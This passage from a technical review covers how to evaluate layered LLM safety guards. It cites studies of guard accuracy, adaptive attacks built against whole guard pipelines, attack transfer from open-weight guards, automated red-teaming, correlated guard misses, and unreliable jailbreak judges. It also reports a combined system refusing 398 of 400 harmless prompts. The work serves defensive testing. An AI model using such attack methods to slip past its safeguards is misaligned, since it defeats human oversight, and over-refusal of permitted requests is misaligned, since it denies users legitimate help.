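| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

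The three best guards lost much of their ability to detect harmful requests. LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to have lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public set and probably about the same share in the new one.

The scores may have fallen so far because the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in the guards' training data, which Young considers plausible but unproven. Another possible reason is that some of the new prompts are ambiguous. For example, the guards were supposed to block a prompt that asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, but many harmless users would ask the same question. Young also wrote the new prompts around styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Because there are only 145 new prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, but that is far too small to explain a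 fall of 57. The results support testing guards on prompts their developers have never had, but they can't be used to estimate how often a guard will fail in use.

Smaller guards sometimes scored higher than larger ones from the same family, and Young suggests that they may generalise better. For LlamaGuard, a simpler explanation is that the smaller guard flags more prompts of all kinds, both harmful and harmless. The 1-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged about 36% of harmless prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter version 3%. Guards' detection rates need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

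A guard's accuracy can also depend on the wording of the template that presents the prompt to it. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one point. An operator who changes the template should therefore repeat the tests.

Two guards answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Young warns that this turns a defensive tool into a source of harmful text. But in most products, the user never sees what the guard writes. The danger is more likely to come from the surrounding software, which may not be able to read a verdict from the guard's answer. If that software treats an unreadable verdict as permission, every such response lets a harmful request through. An operator can prevent this by blocking requests whenever the verdict is unreadable, though this will also block some harmless ones.

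### An attack built against the whole pipeline

Young's prompts were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can adapt to the guards. McKenzie and colleagues tested how much this matters on Qwen3-14B, an open model, with one guard on the prompt and another on the answer. Their best guard was an ordinary Gemma 2 model given instructions and a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned for moderation from the same pretrained model, so training specifically for safety doesn't guarantee a better guard.

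On a set of unambiguously dangerous requests, none of the standard attacks tested got through this pipeline, but an attack built against it succeeded on 71% of the requests. When the researchers prepared the attack on a different pipeline and transferred it to this one, it succeeded on 33%. Attackers had up to 40 tries per request, and only answers with the highest harmfulness rating counted as successes.

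These figures don't carry over directly to commercial systems. The guards were small open models that read each answer only after the model had finished it. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would not work against a guard, such as the exchange classifier, that reads the answer as the model writes it. However, the strict thresholds favoured the defender, though they also blocked many harmless queries. The researchers also found weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components one at a time.

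The first recommendation is to hide which component refused. The guarded model could also write the guards' refusals, so that all refusals look alike. The system could also run a blocked query through the remaining stages before it replies, so that a fast refusal doesn't reveal that the prompt guard blocked it. This should add little computation when guards flag only a tiny share of traffic. However, honest developers would no longer learn why a request failed.

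Preventing transfer is harder. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their guards, or closely related models, as open weights or as a moderation service. They also suggest building guards that differ from any model an attacker could practice on, for example by fine-tuning on private data or starting from an unpublished pretrained model. This secrecy makes outside testing harder, so developers who follow the advice need to give trusted testers special access.

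### Recent tests of deployed guards

Anthropic let government testers from the United States and Britain read its classifiers' scores directly, which let them refine their attacks, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. If testers with this information fail to break a guard, that is better evidence of its strength than a failure by outsiders who learn only whether a request was blocked.

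Automated testing has since raised the standard again. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that the company compared with its paid bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic calls the system Anvil, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. In 24 comparisons on biological topics, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers 23 times and tied once. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. On cybersecurity, Anvil broke the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, in half an hour to three and a half hours.

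Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders may not yet be able to build an equally good system. But human testers can miss severe flaws that a machine finds quickly, so the comparison still weakens any safety claim based on hours of human testing, including the 1,736 hours spent on the system with the probe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until the misuse classifiers that guard them improve. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet at the standard that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

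Independent figures exist for whole systems, but they don't separate the effect of the guards from that of the model's own refusals. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The company keeps its test prompts private so that they don't end up in training data, as public ones can. In November 2026, single attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time on biological weapons and 5.7% on chemical weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would get past Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards 47% of the time. Repeated attempts at one request are probably too similar to be independent, which would lower that figure, but an attacker who learns from each failure could raise it.

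## What tests of the parts predict and how to test the whole

Testing the language model and the steering model separately gives, at best, a range for how often the combined system will fail. That range holds only for the prompts in the test.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmful prompts. The input guard lets 100 of them through, and the steered model would answer 200 of the 1,000. The output guard would pass 100 of 1,000 harmful answers, one for each prompt. If these failures were independent, all three would happen together on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2% of the prompts, or two in 1,000.

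The totals don't show which prompts cause each failure, though. If no prompt causes all three, no harmful answer gets through. If both guards miss the same 100 prompts and the model answers every one of them, 100 harmful answers get through. The joint rate can be anything from 0 to 10%. In general, for $n$ parts with failure rates $p_1,\dots,p_n$ on the same prompts,

$$\max\left(0,\; p_1+\dots+p_n-(n-1)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all fail}) \;\le\; \min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

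Testing the parts on each other's output narrows the range. If the output guard misses 10% of the 200 harmful answers the model wrote, at most 20 can get through, which lowers the upper limit from 10% to 2%.

Even that ceiling does not hold for an attacker who chooses prompts, because the rates are averages over a fixed list. The attacker can search outside the list for a prompt that makes every part fail, then reuse it. For example, the pipeline that McKenzie and colleagues built withstood every standard attack but not the one they designed for it.

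### How often two guards miss the same thing

For two guards, a single number fills the gap between the separate rates and the joint one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses on the same inputs. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the guards tend to miss the same inputs. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents miss the same action. Two language models used as guards each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both models, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the models, close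 to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

A guard's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how much it added when combined with others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three language models had let through.

The good result for rules plus a model may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the guards, since the test didn't include one. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. On one unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 52.9% even without an attacker.

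### Seven safeguards tested apart and together

The formula for joint misses applies only when both guards receive the same input. Attacking each guard separately breaks that condition, because a prompt that gets past one guard may fail against another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) therefore compares separate attacks with attacks on the assembled system.

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B: a filter for improbable text, a check for unusual tokens, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two linear probes, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and an aggregator that runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. An automated search that took these safeguards into account looked for prompts that would get the model to answer 100 harmful requests. The researchers ran the search three times from different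 random starts.

Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of the requests. The guard model cut this to 3% and the aggregator cut it to 65%, while the other five made no measurable difference. With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. The separate attacks had beaten all six on 47% of the requests, so an operator would forecast that rate for the assembled system, but the attack on the assembled system succeeded on 57%. Four pairs of safeguards also did worse than forecast, by 7 to 9 percentage points, and none of the pairs resisted better than its stronger member alone. On Llama 2 7B, which is better defended, the forecast for the six was 1.3% and the result was 6.3%.

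Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but much of it may come simply from randomness in the search. Even with no safeguard present, two runs succeed on somewhat different requests. The correlation between such runs was 0.62. If each run succeeds on 74% of the requests, the formula gives only a 67% chance that both succeed on a given request. The results for the pair of probes fit this explanation closely. Neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the search produced, yet the forecast success rate against the pair was 67% and the actual rate was 75%. An operator who combines separate attack results in this way mistakes some of the search's random failures for protection by the safeguards.

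The assembled system also refused more harmless prompts than its parts did, and randomness in the search can't explain this because no search was involved. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The system prompt and the aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the assembled system refused 398.

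The first attack got past the guard model only 3% of the time, which made the guard model look like the one part worth keeping. The researchers then tried a second attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests, with about a thirtieth as many attempts. This attack was weaker against the unprotected model, succeeding 22% of the time, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time. A part's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports which attack produced it.

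### What the proofs about combining safe parts cover

Experiments supported the idea that safe parts can make an unsafe whole before there were proofs of it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker who uses models one after another. A strong model with good refusals does the difficult but harmless part of a task, and a weaker model with looser refusals does the easy, harmful part. When the task was to write working code with a deliberate security hole, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, even when Llama 2 did both steps, so the gain came from combining the models and not just from splitting the task.

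Pairing Mistral 7B with Opus gave the largest gain, raising the success rate from 24% for Mistral alone to 50%. The strong model never wrote anything harmful in these experiments, so testing it alone would have found no fault.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that such failures are possible in a simple model where rules state which capabilities together produce a new one. The smallest example has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden $f$, and one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Neither an agent with only $u_1$ nor one with only $u_2$ can reach $f$, but the two together can. This couldn't happen if every rule needed just one capability, because if the two agents could reach $f$ together, one of them could reach it alone.

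Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that computer security researchers have studied the effect for decades. The theorem shows that we can't infer safety from the parts alone, but it doesn't show that most combinations are unsafe. It also leads to a test of the whole, which is to list the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden and check whether the pooled capabilities contain any of those sets. The list can be very hard to compute, and it will omit any danger that nobody has written down as a rule.

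Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give a similar proof for agents that exchange messages. Agent $\alpha_k$ sends the number $k$ and stops. Agent $\beta_k$ does something dangerous only if it receives $k$. Each agent is safe alone, as are the pairs $\alpha_1,\beta_2$ and $\alpha_2,\beta_1$. A list of approved agents that allows every safe pair must therefore include all four agents, but it then also allows the unsafe pair $\alpha_1,\beta_1$. An operator could still use a cautious list that leaves out every $\beta$, but such a list forbids some safe pairs.

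Restrictions combine better than capabilities do. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) gave one small model 84 internal dials. Turning a dial down removes part of the model's computation. An operator can set the dials differently for each user, for example to make the model worse at hazardous biology. A user under two restrictions gets the lower of the two restrictions' settings for each dial. If turning a dial down never makes the model better at a forbidden subject, the two restrictions together are at least as strong as either one alone.

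That assumption fails for single dials. In 383 of 2,016 measurements, turning one down raised accuracy, by as much as 4.3 percentage points. The results for combined restrictions were closer to what the theory predicts. On questions held back from the search for good settings, no combination lost more than 2.4 points of the protection that one restriction gave alone. But the restrictions were weak. The biology restriction lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, while a drop of about 40 would have been needed to reduce it to guessing. The cybersecurity restriction had no protective effect on these questions. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether a strong restriction would survive.

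Vanagas and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee exists for usefulness. Suppose the correct answer to every question leads by a score of 1, and each of two restrictions reduces that lead by 0.6. Every answer stays correct under either restriction alone, with a lead of 0.4, but every answer is wrong under both, because the lead falls to −0.2. The security guarantee covers average accuracy, not the worst prompt an attacker can find, and it fails when users under different restrictions share their answers.

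None of these works studies models combined at the token level. Jones and colleagues pass whole outputs from model to model, Spera reasons about agents, as do Franco and Gershenson, and Vanagas and colleagues change settings inside one model. But Spera's counterexample has a close parallel in token-level systems. Suppose model A always opens with agreement and then changes the subject, while model B always refuses but would continue with a harmful answer if made to open with agreement. Neither model ever gives a harmful answer alone. If we average their next-token probabilities equally, the system opens with agreement half the time, because of A, and continues harmfully in half of those cases, because of B. It therefore gives a harmful answer to 25% of requests.

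Adding logits can do damage even at a single token, as in the proxy-tuning example where three models that each refused at least 90% of the time combined into a system that refused 45%. What the parts' results guarantee depends on the rule that combines them:

| Combining rule | What tests of the parts guarantee on the same prompts |
|---|---|
| Strict drafting and checking | The target's results carry over, apart from rounding and software faults |
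| Relaxed drafting and checking | The target's results don't carry over, because the draft model affects the text |
| Gating with a fixed refusal | Harmful answers get through no more often than the most reliable part fails |
| Averaging probabilities | Each next-token probability lies between the models' own, but whole answers have no such limit |
| Adding logits | No limit, even for a single token |
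| Masking | No limit, because the mask can remove every refusal |

### Recording the system and comparing it with its parts

To test the whole system, the evaluator first writes down the version of every model, the combining rule, the steering strength or acceptance rule, the guards' thresholds and order, the prompt templates and the sampling settings, then keeps them all fixed. The evaluator also needs to check the model versions on every call. In Yang's study, the provider used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of 112 batches sent to one of the guards. For 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the returned data that names the model.

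The next step is to run the steered model, each guide, each guard and the combined system on the same inputs. Without the steered model's own results, the others are hard to interpret. In one test in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, a system with a 70-billion-parameter target model refused 83.9% of harmful requests. The target never ran alone on those requests, so the test doesn't show whether drafting changed the refusal rate.

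Block rates can mislead for the same reason. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Running the unchanged system twice also helps, because it shows how much of any later difference could be noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with greedy decoding, 6.3% of the responses changed because the software batched the prompts differently, which altered the rounding.

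The evaluator should then test whether the steered model and the combined system are equivalent within a margin fixed in advance, such as the three points used in the study of speculative decoding. The number of prompts needed depends on how often the two systems' outcomes differ. If they differ on 10% of the prompts, equally often in each direction, it takes about 300 prompts for a 90% confidence interval to fit within three points either way, and about 2,700 for one point.

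A margin of three percentage points may be too wide for harmful answers. It would allow their rate to rise from 1% to almost 4%, which would raise an attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten independent tries from about 10% to about a third.

### Varying the settings and attacking the whole

Testing at one setting can't show how close the system is to failing. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with the guide switched off, at its normal strength and well above it, or with a range of acceptance rules for drafted text. The evaluator should also plot safety and usefulness separately, because in the experiments behind SecureSD safety often began to fall long before scores on ordinary tasks did.

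The next step is an adaptive attack on the assembled system. The attacker should know how the parts fit together, have whatever access a real attacker could get, and start from prompts that already work on the steered model alone. The test should use at least two very different attack methods, because one guard model let through 3% of one attack and 19% of another.

The test also needs an attack that can succeed. Against Llama 2 without safeguards, the search by Alotaibi and Ahmed succeeded on only 15% of requests. When it then failed in all 300 attempts against the seven safeguards, they reported only that it had found no successful attack within its budget.

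Even if tries are independent, 300 failed attacks in a row only put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the attack's success rate. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At a 1% success rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. To lower the upper bound to 0.01%, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tries without a success.

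An average success rate of 1% can also describe very different systems. Every request might have a 1% chance of success on each try, or one request in a hundred might always succeed while the rest never do. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker has answers to about 63% of them in the first case and 1% in the second. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines separate measures for the average success per attempt and for the share of requests on which any of $N$ attempts succeeds. A test report should give both, along with $N$.

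The evaluator must run the attack with the guards set to the thresholds the operator will use, and should measure refusals of harmless requests at those same thresholds. Otherwise a developer can report safety results from strict settings and usefulness results from lenient ones. The harmless requests should resemble the product's own traffic. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

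### Checking the judge

Most evaluators use an automated judge to decide whether an answer counts as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of answers. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods.

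The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer handles each. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) on the first set, at 81.2%. JADES's developers built one of the sets, so its lead on the other, which a rival judge's developers built, is better evidence of its accuracy.

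A judge can report a nearly accurate success rate even when many of its verdicts are wrong. People labelled 73 of the 330 answers in the second set as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures for JailbreakBench imply that its judge found 55 of these, missed 18 and wrongly flagged 30 other answers. It would report a success rate of 26%, close to the true rate of 22%, despite being wrong about 48 answers.

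False alarms matter most when a system is well defended. If a judge catches a share $r$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the evaluator can estimate the true rate as

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{r - f}$$

On the second set, JADES caught about 92% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others. If a system's true failure rate were 1%, JADES would report 4.8%, and about four in five of the reported failures would be false. The formula recovers the 1%, but at such low rates a small error in $f$ changes the estimate a lot. If the evaluator believed that $f$ was 3% instead of 3.9%, the estimate would double to 2%. When few answers are flagged, it is safer to have people read every flagged answer.

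Other judges make the opposite mistake. Gao (2026), *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked judges against 596 answers with human labels. For every 100 harmful answers, a classifier trained for the task found 97 and wrongly flagged about 19 harmless ones. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6 and 65 of every 100 harmful answers. Gao recommends that researchers publish their judge's error rates on a sample with human labels and use those rates to correct the success rate.

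An automated judge may also decline to score a response. In the experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the main judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second judge found 167 of these harmful. Counting the unscored responses as safe would have lowered the measured success of the main attack by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. One of the researchers also read 618 responses, most of them hard cases, and called 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated judges. So the evaluator should have people read some of the responses the judge rated safe as well as some it rated harmful.

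Changing the judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the scores were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

The problem grows when the same judge also guides the search for an attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, a 2026 paper on jailbreak evaluation, the success rate of one attack on the same model ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on which language model guided the search and scored the result. An attack found this way may satisfy the judge without getting a useful answer. Using a separate judge for the final score avoids this, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not use their judge in the search.

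Repeating the whole measurement shows how much of a result is due to chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that an attack with a reported success rate of 70% may score 50% or 85% when replicated, because both the attack and the judge are partly random. It proposes counting a prompt as successful only if it works in every one of several trials. That is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it would make a defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker needs a prompt to work only once.

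### Repeating the tests

The system needs new tests whenever a model, guide, guard, threshold, template, schema or acceptance rule changes, or when the guards run in a different order. The quickest check is to run the stored prompts through the old and new versions and compare the outcomes. Rerunning old attack prompts can reveal that a known weakness has returned, but those prompts were built for the old system, so a clean result doesn't replace a new adaptive attack.

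Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt advise developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because any newly released model might combine with it in a harmful way.
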